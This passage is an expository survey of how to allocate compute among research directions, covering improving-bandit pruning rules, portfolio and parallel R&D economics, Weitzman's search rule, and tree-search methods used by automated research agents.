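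Blum and Ravichandran proved that random choices improve this to about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and that no rule can do fundamentally better. In the case behind their proof, applied to 16 directions and 64 units, all 16 directions improve at the same rate for 16 units, then 15 level off and one keeps improving. Finding out whether a direction is the good one takes more than 16 units, so the budget can test at most about four, and the chance that the good one is among them is about a quarter. For larger numbers of directions, they proved that the guaranteed share is at most $3/\sqrt{k}$, which is 30% for 100 directions and 3% for 10,000. These results are for the sum of the scores, but the paper shows that they carry over to the best single score.

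Their simple rule for dropping a direction needs the length of the run, $T$, and an estimate $m$ of the score that the best direction would reach by the end.

1. Pick an untried direction at random.
2. Keep working on it as long as its score after $t$ units is above $mt/T$.
3. When the score falls to that line, drop the direction and return to step 1.

The line starts at zero and rises steadily to $m$. Under diminishing returns, the best direction gains at least as much early as late, so its curve never falls below the line and the rule never drops that direction.

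With $m = 0.90$ and 30 units, the line reaches A's 0.60 after 20 units. If the rule happens to start with A, it moves to B with ten units left and finishes at 0.80. If it starts with B, it finishes at 0.90. (When nobody knows $m$, the rule spends half the budget estimating it, and the guarantee becomes weaker by a factor that grows with $\ln k$.)

Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, showed that a stricter line is safe when directions make most of their gains early. They replace $mt/T$ with roughly $m(t/T)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule drops A after about 13 units, which leaves enough time for B to reach 0.90. If every direction gains early enough to justify this value, the loss factor grows roughly as the cube root of $k$ instead of the square root. For 64 directions,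 that means 4 instead of 8, ignoring constants. Using the stricter line requires knowing that the gains come early. Blum and colleagues suggest learning the right $\alpha$ from the curves of similar past projects, which a laboratory could do if it keeps its old experiment logs.

Research by AI agents often breaks the assumption of diminishing returns. Xing and colleagues followed one run in which a model wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a square. The score reached 0.67 of the best published result after 88 rounds, stayed there for 233 rounds, then rose to 0.82 and stalled again. At round 438, the model tried a standard numerical optimiser instead of placing the circles by hand, and the score jumped to 0.98. Any rule that assumed diminishing returns would have ended the run long before then.

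But cutting that run would have done little harm to a team with several other runs. Another run with the same model and settings found the optimiser at round 13 and scored 0.998 by round 24. When only the best result counts, cutting a run that starts slowly matters only if no other run scores as high as it would have.

### Gupta and colleagues' comparison of 30 search recipes

The most thorough test of pruning in automated research comes from Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They studied systems in which a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and a search recipe decides which earlier program the model should modify next. They compared 30 recipes across all 12 pairings of four open models (3 billion to 120 billion parameters) with three mathematical problems. The models wrote more than 3.1 million candidates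 in total.

The three problems were the circle packing above, the Heilbronn problem (the smallest-triangle task that Xing and colleagues also used), and finding a function that scores well on an inequality.

Gupta and colleagues used greedy search as the baseline. They ran it 100 times per pair with a smaller model and 30 times per pair with a larger one to see how much its results vary by luck. Each other recipe got five runs per pair, with as many candidates per run as the baseline. They then compared the best of those five runs with the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs, and repeated the draw 100,000 times.

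No recipe was reliably better than greedy search. The closest was a form of epsilon-greedy that modified a random earlier program 20% of the time. In 91% of the comparisons, it beat greedy search on at least seven of the 12 pairs. A single recipe no better than greedy search would do this well only 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). But with 30 recipes, at least one is quite likely to look this good by luck. After a standard correction for the number of recipes, the p-value was 0.678, which is no evidence of an advantage.

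The effect of the 20% rule also varied widely between pairs. With the 20-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on the triangle problem from 0.83 to 0.92 and left circle packing unchanged at 0.97. Always modifying a random earlier program was clearly too much exploration for the smallest model, whose average on circle packing fell from 0.71 to 0.62. The most elaborate recipes, based on OpenEvolve, which adds several parallel populations, did worst. One of them beat greedy search on a majority of pairs in only 3% of the comparisons.

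If nobody can tell in advance which recipe suits a problem, one option is to start several and stop the weak ones early. This works only if early scores help predict final ones. Gupta and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the early order of the runs matches the final order and about 0 if they are unrelated. After 10% of a run, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.47 across the 12 pairs. After 50%, it was above 0.70 for 11 pairs and 0.65 for the other. Some of this increase is automatic because they used each run's best score so far. If a run finds its best result by halfway, its halfway and final scores are the same.

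They then compared ways to spend a budget equal to five full runs. The best schedule started 12 runs with different recipes and cut them to five, then two, then one at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full length. This used $12 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 20$ quarter-runs, or the equivalent of five full runs.

| Use of the budget | Average final score (%) |
|---|---|
| One random recipe, five full runs | 82.49 |
| Greedy search, five full runs | 84.35 |
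| Five random recipes, one full run each | 84.54 |
| 17 recipes, cut to one at 25% | 84.87 |
| Nine recipes, cut to one at 50% | 85.09 |
| 12 recipes, cut to five, two and one | 85.75 |

Every pruning schedule tested beat both greedy search and the five unpruned recipes on average. Several gradual cuts did better than one drastic cut, as expected if early scores are informative but unreliable.

The 12-recipe schedule beat greedy search by 1.40 points on average, but about 63% of that gain came from a single model-problem pair, the smallest model on the triangle problem, where the score rose from 24.50 to 35.07. For the next smallest model on the same problem, the schedule scored lower than greedy search, 52.42 against 56.05. Keeping only one of 17 runs at the 25% mark lowered that model's score to 45.48, compared with 51.08 for the unpruned recipes. Runs that start slowly and improve later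 would produce this pattern, although Gupta and colleagues did not test for them. With the same cut, the smallest model scored 35.82, slightly above its 35.07 under the 12-recipe schedule.

Gupta and colleagues simulated the pruning schedules instead of running them live. They drew from their stored runs at random, applied the cuts and recorded what would have happened. This is reasonable, since a cut doesn't change how the surviving runs continue. But each recipe other than greedy search had only five stored runs per pair, so the 100,000 simulated trials reuse the same few runs many times. The reported standard error of 0.02 covers only the randomness of the draws. All three problems also have quick, exact scoring, and early scores may be less informative in research where a single experiment takes days.

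### BaSE: a bandit over parallel runs

Pruning permanently ends a run, whereas bandit rules can return to a neglected one. Xing and colleagues used such rules to divide 512 model calls among ten parallel runs. Their system, BaSE (for "Bandit-based Self-Evolving"), starts each run with one call. For every later call, a bandit rule picks a run based on each run's past scores and number of calls so far, and the model proposes a new program from the chosen run's history. At the end, BaSE returns the best program from any run.

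The runs differ only by chance, but their results vary widely. As in the circle-packing case, how well a run does often depends on which kind of solution the model happens to try early.

Xing and colleagues report that, across eight pairs of a model and a problem, BaSE improved the mean score by 12.3% over the best of three existing systems on each pair. All three systems maintain several populations of programs within a single run. The best existing system on each pair averaged 0.80 of the best published result, and BaSE averaged 0.90.

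Only part of that gain comes from the bandit rule. Dividing the calls between the ten runs at random or in rotation, whichever was better on each pair, averaged 0.85, so the bandit rules added about 6%. That estimate is generous because the BaSE figure uses whichever of three bandit rules did best on each pair. Thompson sampling alone averaged 0.89. About 94% of the improvement over random or rotating division came from the two pairs that used the triangle problem, where results varied widely between repetitions. Adaptive division made little difference on the other six pairs.

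The speed gains look somewhat more consistent. When both methods reached a given target score, Thompson sampling needed about 40% fewer rounds on average than random division.

Xing and colleagues describe BaSE's bandit rules as a heuristic and leave open whether they have guarantees. A rule designed to minimize extreme regret would fit the goal better, but with about 50 calls per run, it would have little data on rare high scores.

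The number of runs also affects the score. On a problem about spacing 16 points evenly, BaSE with the UCB rule and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 with two runs, 0.96 with five, ten or 20, and 0.86 with 50. With only two runs, both can easily start badly. With 50, each run gets about ten of the 512 calls on average, and a promising one may not get enough to develop.

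## Portfolios of research directions

Bandit rules and pruning mostly score each direction on its own record. A team chooses the directions in a portfolio as a set, and the set's value also depends on how likely they are to succeed or fail together. Ten directions give little protection if they would all fail for the same reason.

### Parallel development

Military planners have long paid for several routes to the same goal. Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that in 1942 the US government backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. The ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two methods that looked best in December 1941, but by November 1942 it had proved intractable and the government had cancelled its production plant.

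Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, analysed when the US Air Force should run parallel R&D projects. The case for them was clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. AI research often meets the last condition, since a small experiment can come before an expensive training run.

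Scherer retells an example that Nelson published in 1961 about a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is easy or hard to finish. Finishing an easy design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while a hard one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being easy. The Air Force finishes an easy design if it has found one and a hard one otherwise.

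| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having to finish a hard design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best.

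Scherer added the last plan, which Nelson did not consider. It costs the least because the team stops building prototypes as soon as one turns out to be easy. It is the best of the four plans if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

Plans can also mix the two approaches. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The large batches come last because an early success would make them unnecessary, and the final 17 projects go ahead only about 11% of the time.

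### How research differs from investing

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, start from the observation that when several projects pursue the same goal, often only the best result is useful. The returns on a financial portfolio, by contrast, add up.

Correlation between projects can change a research portfolio's expected payoff as well as its risk. Suppose each of two projects has a 50% chance of producing something worth 100. If the values add up, the expected total is 100 and correlation affects only the risk. If a second success adds nothing, the expected value is 75 when the projects are independent, 50 when they succeed or fail together, and 100 when exactly one is certain to succeed. The last case can happen in basic research if there is a single right approach and nobody knows which it is.

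Variance, which investors usually try to limit, can again be an advantage when only the best result counts. Dasgupta and Maskin compare two projects, one with quality uniformly distributed between 4 and 5 and the other between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5. The better of two independent projects has an expected quality of 4.67 if both have the narrower range, and 4.89 if one has the wider range. A bad result from the wider-range project does little harm because the other project's result can be used instead.

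Dasgupta and Maskin's main result is that rival teams choose projects that are too similar when the winner takes the whole reward. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that the rival will succeed where the team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so the team has too little reason to move. A laboratory that rewards only the team with the top score could create the same problem internally.

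### Correlated bets

If a team pursues nine independent directions, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 61%, the same as for the nine attempts on the risky direction described earlier.

Now suppose that all nine depend on the same premise, such as that a model's errors come from gaps in its training data. The premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each direction independently has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each direction still has a 10% chance of success overall, but the chance of at least one success is now $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^9)$, or 43%.

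| How the nine directions are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 61% |
| Three separate premises, with three directions on each | 57% |
| Two separate premises, with five directions on one and four on the other | 53% |
| One shared premise | 43% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% |

The expected number of successes is 0.9 in every row. When directions share a premise, they tend to succeed together, even though one success would have been enough.

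Adding more directions on the same premise cannot raise the chance of at least one success above 50%. A tenth such direction would add only 1.3 percentage points, while an independent direction with the same 10% chance of success would add 5.7. Even an independent direction with a 2.4% chance would add as much as the tenth direction on the shared premise.

The number of directions in a portfolio is therefore a misleading measure of how diversified it is, perhaps especially when they all come from agents that use the same language model. Teams rarely have enough data to estimate correlations between directions, but as a rough substitute they can list what each direction assumes and count how many directions would fail if a given assumption were false.

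### Weitzman's rule for what to try first

A team doesn't have to start all its directions at once. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order for investigating options one at a time when only the best one found will be used. In his model, each option is a closed box. Opening it costs $c$ and reveals a prize $x$. The searcher knows each box's cost and the probability of each possible prize in advance, and can stop at any time to take the best prize found so far.

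Suppose the searcher already has a prize worth $z$. Opening a box helps only if $x$ is larger than $z$, so the expected gain is $\mathbb{E}[\max(x - z, 0)]$. This gain shrinks as $z$ rises, and at one value of $z$ it equals the cost:

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(x - z, 0)].$$

This $z$ is the box's reservation value. If the box were the only one left, the searcher should open it when holding a prize worth less than $z$ and leave it closed when holding one worth more.

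Suppose direction A costs 15 and pays 100 or 55 with equal probability. Direction B costs 20 and pays 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

- For A, only the payoff of 100 is above $z$, so $15 = 0.5(100 - z)$ and $z = 70$.
- For B, $20 = 0.2(240 - z)$, so $z = 140$.

Weitzman proved that the searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The searcher therefore opens B first, although its expected profit is only 28, compared with 62.5 for A. If B pays 240, the search ends, because 240 exceeds A's reservation value of 70. If B pays nothing, the searcher opens A.

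Starting with B is worth 78 on average, and starting with A is worth 75. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) notes, a searcher who opens A first should go on to open B whatever A contains. That order always incurs both costs. Starting with B avoids A's cost of 15 one time in five, which saves 3 on average. (Weitzman's original version, about two industrial technologies, includes development delays and interest, which narrow the difference to 56.3 against 55.9.)

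The reservation value depends only on the payoffs that exceed it. If A's lower payoff fell from 55 to zero, its reservation value would still be 70, because a low payoff is never a reason to stop searching. For a direction that either pays $R$ with probability $p$ or pays nothing, the formula simplifies to $z = R - c/p$. If several directions could produce the same result, the searcher should first try the one with the highest chance of success per unit of compute. A direction with a 5% chance that takes one GPU-hour should come before one with a 40% chance that takes ten.

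Weitzman lists many conditions under which the rule can fail, several of them common in research. For example, a searcher who can afford to open only one box should open A. The rule also assumes that opening a box fully reveals its value, whereas one attempt on a research direction usually leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the order and the stopping point can both change if the searcher may take a box without opening it, as when a team adopts a method untested. In the example, a searcher who found nothing in B would then take A unopened and save 15.

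Independence is probably the most important assumption for research, and the Gittins index also requires it. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favor boxes whose contents give information about other boxes, but he saw no simple rule for doing so.

Suppose the team uses the first of its nine attempts to test the premise that the nine directions share. If the premise is true, the team uses the other eight attempts on directions that depend on it, each with a 20% chance of success. If it is false, the team uses them on eight unrelated directions, each with a 10% chance. The overall chance of at least one success is then 70%, compared with 43% for starting all nine directions at once and 61% for nine independent directions. This gain requires a test that takes no more compute than one attempt and gives a clear result, and many research premises have no such test.

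### How much to spend on each direction

Weitzman's rule covers the order of investigation but not how much to spend on each direction. Let $v_i(b)$ be the value of spending $b$ on direction $i$. If these values add up and every direction has diminishing returns, the best division gives each funded direction the same marginal return:

$$v_1'(b_1) = v_2'(b_2) = \dots$$

If one direction had a higher marginal return than another, moving some of the budget to it would increase the total return. A direction should get nothing if even its first unit of budget would return less than the marginal return shared by the funded directions.

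A team that compares average returns can easily overspend on its leading direction. Suppose the team needs one success, and direction A has a 50% chance of being workable while direction B has a 20% chance. Each attempt succeeds 30% of the time if the direction is workable and never if it isn't. Each failure makes that direction less likely to be workable, which lowers the chance that the next attempt on it succeeds.

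| Failures so far on that direction | Next attempt on A | Next attempt on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 1.7% |

The first four attempts should go to A and the fifth to B, because a first attempt on B is then slightly more likely to succeed than a fifth on A. With a budget of ten attempts, A should get seven and B three. This gives a 53% chance of success, compared with 51% for an equal split and 49% for giving all ten to A.

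This reasoning fails when a direction produces nothing until it has received some minimum investment. Suppose each direction needs 20 GPU-hours before it has any chance of working, and then succeeds 30% of the time. With 60 GPU-hours, a team can finish three directions and have a 66% chance of at least one success. If it gives 10 GPU-hours to each of six directions, it finishes none and has no chance of success. Yet that division satisfies the equation above, because one more hour on any of the six would add nothing. When there is a threshold, a team should fund only as many directions as it can finish. Dasgupta and Maskin argue for parallel research but make a related exception, which is that a single project is best if returns to scale increase strongly enough.

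### Should alignment researchers spread out or stack?

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, disagree about whether to spread out over many approaches or concentrate on a few. One worry about spreading out is that it may not bring success any sooner. In a toy model, every researcher with a distinctive vision succeeds, but only after 30 years on their own path. The first success then comes 30 years after the first researcher began, however many others start their own paths later.

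Critics of the model reply that most paths probably lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so each new path raises the chance that at least one person is on a good one. Paths may also differ in length. If each is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, the average wait is 30 years with a single path, 20 years for the shortest of three, and 14 years for the shortest of nine. The wait never falls below ten years, however many paths there are. One critic concedes that although parallel work helps, some minimum of sequential time may remain.

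Researchers also disagree about whether they could concentrate on the same directions if they wanted to. One view is that good alignment work depends on personal intuitions, which are rare and lead people in different directions. Another is that most aspiring researchers have their own intuitions but believe they must fit into someone else's agenda to get paid. If the second view is right, the field may be less diverse than its members' ideas.

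Another argument for stacking is that advanced AI may arrive very soon, so researchers should strengthen existing approaches and persuade AI companies to use them. On this view, several approaches applied to the same system each make it somewhat safer, and their benefits add up. This weakens the case for a portfolio meant to ensure that at least one approach succeeds.

Much of the dispute depends on how widely the paths vary and how much time a second researcher saves on an existing one. Scherer notes that adding talent to a project saves time, but with diminishing returns. That suggests putting a few people on each promising path before opening many more, unless the paths vary so much that a new one is worth more than another researcher on an existing one. Some participants favor spreading out while the field is young and concentrating as some directions prove better than others, which is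 essentially explore-then-commit.

### Algorithm portfolios

A portfolio can consist of search procedures instead of research topics. In an algorithm portfolio, several procedures, or several copies of one procedure, share a budget for solving the same problem.

Running several independent copies of a search can save time even on a single processor. Suppose a search takes one hour half the time and 100 hours otherwise, averaging 50.5 hours. If eight independent copies share the processor equally, the first finishes after about eight hours unless all eight are slow, and the average wait falls to about 11 hours. But if the copies are perfectly correlated, sharing the processor makes the wait eight times as long.

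*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) applied the idea to a language model that tries to speed up computer programs. Yang and Cao compared four fixed search methods on 12 AutoLab tasks, with 500 evaluations per run and three runs per task. The methods were greedy search from many starting copies, tree search, evolutionary search and beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best candidates each round. No method was the most efficient on every task. Beam search often improved fastest at the start, while evolutionary search did best on tasks where many edits crashed the program.

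Their alternative, fluid search, maintains up to 64 chains of edits and uses a UCB-style rule to choose which one gets the next evaluation. A chain ranks higher if its recent edits have helped, if its current program is close to the best found, or if it has had few evaluations. Yang and Cao measured efficiency by averaging the best score so far over the whole run, so early improvements count for more. On a scale where 1 is the best score that any method reached on a task, fluid search averaged 0.780 and beam search, the best fixed method, averaged 0.718. Choosing the best fixed method for each task with hindsight would have given 0.784.

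The result suggests that a team can lose little by not knowing the right method in advance. The portfolio itself may account for only part of the gain, because fluid search also restarts stalled chains from an archive of earlier programs, lets chains repair crashed code and begins with only 16 chains. Yang and Cao designed several of these features after seeing how the fixed methods behaved on the same 12 tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on new tasks.

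### OpenAI's sweep of mathematics problems

In October 2026, OpenAI released the results of a very wide and shallow search. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 major open problems and released solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

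Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much compute costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems used about as much compute as the successful ones, the whole sweep cost $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result.

Each of these problems is worth solving on its own, so the payoffs add up as they do in a financial portfolio, whereas only the best of the nine directions counts. If the model lacks some technique, it may fail on every problem that needs it. This correlation makes the total payoff less predictable but does not lower its expected value.

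The main question is therefore whether to spend the next three hours on a new problem or on one the model has already failed to solve. A first try produced something about 9% of the time. A second try on a failed problem would probably do worse on average, since the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard for the model. This favors trying new problems while untouched ones of similar value and difficulty remain.

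A wide sweep also needs an easy way to separate real successes from mistakes. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians have to read the others, which is much of the work of the search. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

One of the most important results is a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. So even in this release, OpenAI seems to have combined a shallow pass over thousands of problems with much more compute on at least one.

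## Tree search over branching research directions

The methods described so far choose from a fixed list of directions, but research soon suggests new ones. Suppose an agent trains an image classifier and finds that most of its errors are on rare classes. It might then try showing those classes more often during training or generating extra examples of them, neither of which was on the original list. Tree search can add such directions because it keeps earlier results as branching points and chooses which one to develop next.

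*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) calls the choice in a bandit problem flat because trying an option changes what the searcher believes about it but leaves the same options available. In a tree, an attempt also opens up new attempts, so it can be worth making even if it has no chance of being the best result itself.

Say the best score so far is 0.70. One option is a small adjustment that is certain to add 0.01. Another is to rewrite the data pipeline, which will score no more than 0.65 but allows a follow-up with a 30% chance of scoring 0.80. With one attempt left, the rewrite cannot improve the best score. With two left, the rewrite and its follow-up add 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 on average, compared with 0.02 for two adjustments.

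### One round of the search

Most tree-searching research agents adapt Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is an attempt, with its code and score, and the root is the empty project. A branch is an attempt together with everything developed from it, so a branch near the root corresponds roughly to a direction. The search repeats four steps:

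1. Selection: start at the root and keep moving to the most promising child, until reaching an attempt that may have another child.
2. Expansion: have the language model write a new attempt based on the selected one.
3. Evaluation: run the new attempt and score it.
4. Backpropagation: pass the score up to every ancestor of the new attempt, and add one to each ancestor's count of visits.

A Go-playing system may have to play out the rest of a game to evaluate a position. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) skips this step because running a finished program gives a score directly.

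*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes a Google agent for machine-learning competitions that expands its search tree in three ways. It can start a new branch by drafting a new solution from the root, or continue an existing branch by improving a working solution or debugging one that crashed.

### UCT and PUCT

The usual rule for selection is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It applies the UCB1 idea again at every node on the way down. If a node has had $N$ visits, and its child $i$ has had $n_i$ visits with an average score of $\bar{x}_i$, the search moves to the child with the highest

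$$\bar{x}_i + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

The exploration constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus a node gets for having few visits. With $C = \sqrt{2}$, the formula is the same as UCB1's.

Suppose a parent has had 20 visits. Child A has had 12 of them and averages 0.62, while child B has had three and averages 0.50. (The other five are the parent's own run and four attempts that crashed and left no child.) Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.00, the indices are

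- A: $0.62 + C\sqrt{3.00/12} \approx 0.62 + 0.50\,C$
- B: $0.50 + C\sqrt{3.00/3} \approx 0.50 + 1.00\,C$

B has the higher index when $0.50\,C$ exceeds 0.12, which means when $C$ is above about 0.24. The constant also determines how long the search stays with B. If B's average remains at 0.50, the search behaves as follows:

| Exploration constant | Visits to B before returning to A |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
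| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.41 | 6 |

PUCT, the other common rule, can use a guess about each child's prospects from before any trial:

$$\bar{x}_i + C\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_i}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that a trained model assigns to child $i$. Chess and Go programs get it from a neural network that has learned which moves tend to be good. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) leaves out $P_i$ because someone would have to design it separately for every task. Without $P_i$, PUCT differs from UCT mainly in how quickly the bonus shrinks. If the parent's visits stay at 20, increasing a child's visits from 3 to 12 halves its UCT bonus and cuts its PUCT bonus to less than a third. In the example, PUCT without $P_i$ chooses B when $C$ exceeds about 0.16.

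Neither formula counts the value of the follow-up to the pipeline rewrite. Tuisov starts from an ideal rule that would value an attempt by how much it is likely to improve the final choice, then lists what UCT leaves out when approximating that rule. The list includes how far apart the leading options are, any connection between branches, and the value of the attempts that a new one makes possible. The rewrite's 0.65 therefore counts against its branch until someone tries the follow-up. But the tree keeps the rewritten code, so the search can return to it when its bonus has grown large enough.

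### Passing up the average or the best score

The formulas above use a branch's average score, but backpropagation could instead carry its best score up the tree. Suppose B's three attempts scored 0.10, 0.55 and 0.85, while all 12 of A's scored between 0.58 and 0.66. A has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.50, but B's best score is at least 0.19 above A's, so a search using best scores would choose B even without an exploration bonus.

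A direction's best score never falls, which is a weakness even when only the best result counts. If the 0.85 was luck, B keeps its lead however many of its later attempts fail, and only the bonus can move the search away. An average drops as those attempts fail, but early failures can also keep it low after a recent breakthrough, as happened with the direction that started slowly.

Fang and Wang pass up averages, on the reasoning that selection needs to know how productive further work on a branch is likely to be, and its single best program may say little about that. Zou and colleagues report that AIRA, a research agent from 2025, also uses running averages. A compromise is to average scores after stretching the top of the scale. Fang and Wang first rescale scores so that the worst in the tree is 0 and the best is 1, then apply

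$$\varphi(r) = \frac{e^{r/T} - 1}{e^{1/T} - 1}.$$

With the default $T = 0.3$, a score 50% of the way up the range counts as 0.16, and a score 90% of the way up counts as 0.71. So one excellent attempt raises its branch's average much more than several mediocre ones do.

### A new branch or a deeper one

A chess position has a fixed set of legal moves, but a language model can write a different program every time it sees the same prompt, so there is no natural limit to the number of children an attempt can have. The simplest solution is to fix the number in advance. If every node must have five children before the search can expand any of them, a chain of four improvements takes at least 16 attempts, because three full sets of five must come before the fourth improvement. The same chain would take four attempts if the search always continued from the latest result.

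Misaki and colleagues at Sakana AI object to a fixed width for the opposite reason. Drawing more answers from the same prompt often keeps producing better ones, so a cap on the number of children prevents the search from making full use of a large budget.

Progressive widening lets the limit on a node's children grow with its number of visits. In a common version, a node with $n$ visits may have up to $\sqrt{n}$ children, so it gets its second child after four visits and its third after nine. This rule does not depend on the node's score. Fang and Wang's version starts with a limit of three and raises it by one at 64 visits and again at 128. Only the root and nodes with scores in the top quarter of the tree qualify for these increases. Nodes in the bottom quarter are limited to one child.

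A more direct approach is to compare a possible new branch with the existing ones. Fang and Wang do this with a virtual child, representing an untried attempt. The search estimates its score by drawing at random from the scores recorded under the same parent, and gives it the bonus of a child with an average number of visits. If the virtual child has the highest index, the language model writes a new attempt under that parent. Otherwise the search moves down to the best real child.

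In the earlier example, the average child has had 7.5 visits and the recorded scores average about 0.60. Using PUCT with $C = 1$, without stretching the scores or penalizing crashes, the index is about 1.12 for the virtual child, 0.96 for A and 1.62 for B. The search would therefore rank returning to B first, starting something new second and returning to A third.

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) uses the virtual child in a search where each node takes hours of GPU time. Its system, LLMZero, looks for good ways to continue training a language model by reinforcement learning. Each node is a phase of training, and a whole search has between four and 16 of them. A child can load its parent's partly trained model and continue with different settings, so several branches can reuse one early phase. Every 15 minutes, an agent decides whether to stop the current run by comparing it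 with the best finished one. It stopped 62% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40–60% of GPU time.

LLMZero also requires a minimum proportion of runs from scratch. When there are fewer than a fifth as many of these as runs that continue earlier ones, the next run must start from the original model, and the agent that designs it is not allowed to see the saved checkpoints. This rule did not affect the result in the main experiments, because the best strategy on all four tasks grew from the first run. With a deliberately bad first configuration, it raised the final score from 51.5% to 56.1%.

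On the four tasks, LLMZero beat a coding agent by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Like LLMZero, the coding agent could resume from any checkpoint, but it had no tree search and could not read training curves as images, so tree search may account for only part of the difference.

Misaki and colleagues use Thompson sampling for the same decision in AB-MCTS (adaptive branching MCTS). Every node has an extra option, GEN, for generating a new child. The method draws a possible score for GEN and for each existing child, then follows the highest. If GEN scores highest, the search adds a child to that node; otherwise, it moves down to the highest-scoring child and repeats the draw. Whether the tree grows wider or deeper therefore depends on results instead of a preset number of children.

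Misaki and colleagues found that AB-MCTS consistently beat both standard MCTS and repeated sampling from the original prompt on coding and machine-learning tasks. When Fang and Wang later tested it on 82 hard programming problems with a different language model, AB-MCTS solved 17.1%, compared with 18.1% for standard MCTS and 19.1% for their own method, ExTS. One percentage point is less than one problem out of 82, so these results barely distinguish the three methods.

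### What research agents use

The best-known research agents all use tree search, but their search rules differ. Zou and colleagues describe AIDE as alternating between improving its best working program and debugging a randomly chosen broken one. AI Scientist-v2 uses best-first search, which develops the most promising attempt anywhere in the tree, and has a language model keep a journal that carries lessons between branches. AIRA uses UCT and creates several child nodes at a time.

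MARS also uses UCT, but not to decide when to start a new branch from the root. It can start a new draft only when the best score has stopped improving for a set number of working attempts, or when the search reaches a dead end. It allows at most two improvements per working solution and ten rounds of debugging per crash.

MARS also penalises slow experiments by multiplying each rescaled score by $(t/L)^{-0.07}$, where $t$ is the running time and $L$ the time limit. A solution that trains in one hour gets a reward about 10% higher than an equally good one that takes four. With this penalty, 19.5% of the solutions MARS tried improved on its best so far, compared with 16.1% without it, a difference of less than two standard errors. Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, with an exponent of −0.15, and found that the search then favoured trivial models that ran quickly.

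MARS won a medal in 56.0% of its runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. AIRA-dojo, AIRA's public software, won a medal in 37.8% of its runs, and AIDE in 32.4%. All three used the same language model and had one GPU for 24 hours per competition.

Most of that gap can't be credited to the search rule, because MARS also splits its code into separately tested files and keeps a memory of lessons from earlier attempts. Removing the memory drastically reduced performance. Of the lessons about solutions that MARS reused, 63% came from a different branch. UCT can't represent this transfer between branches because it treats them as unrelated, as the bandit rules do with directions.

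Toledo and colleagues, who built AIRA, tested the search rule more directly in 2025. They kept AIDE's operators (the routines that draft, improve and debug code) and changed how the agent chose which attempt to work on. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), MCTS and evolutionary search brought only marginal benefits, and the operators were a key bottleneck. One likely reason is that choosing a better starting point changes little if the "improve" routine makes much the same small edit to every attempt.

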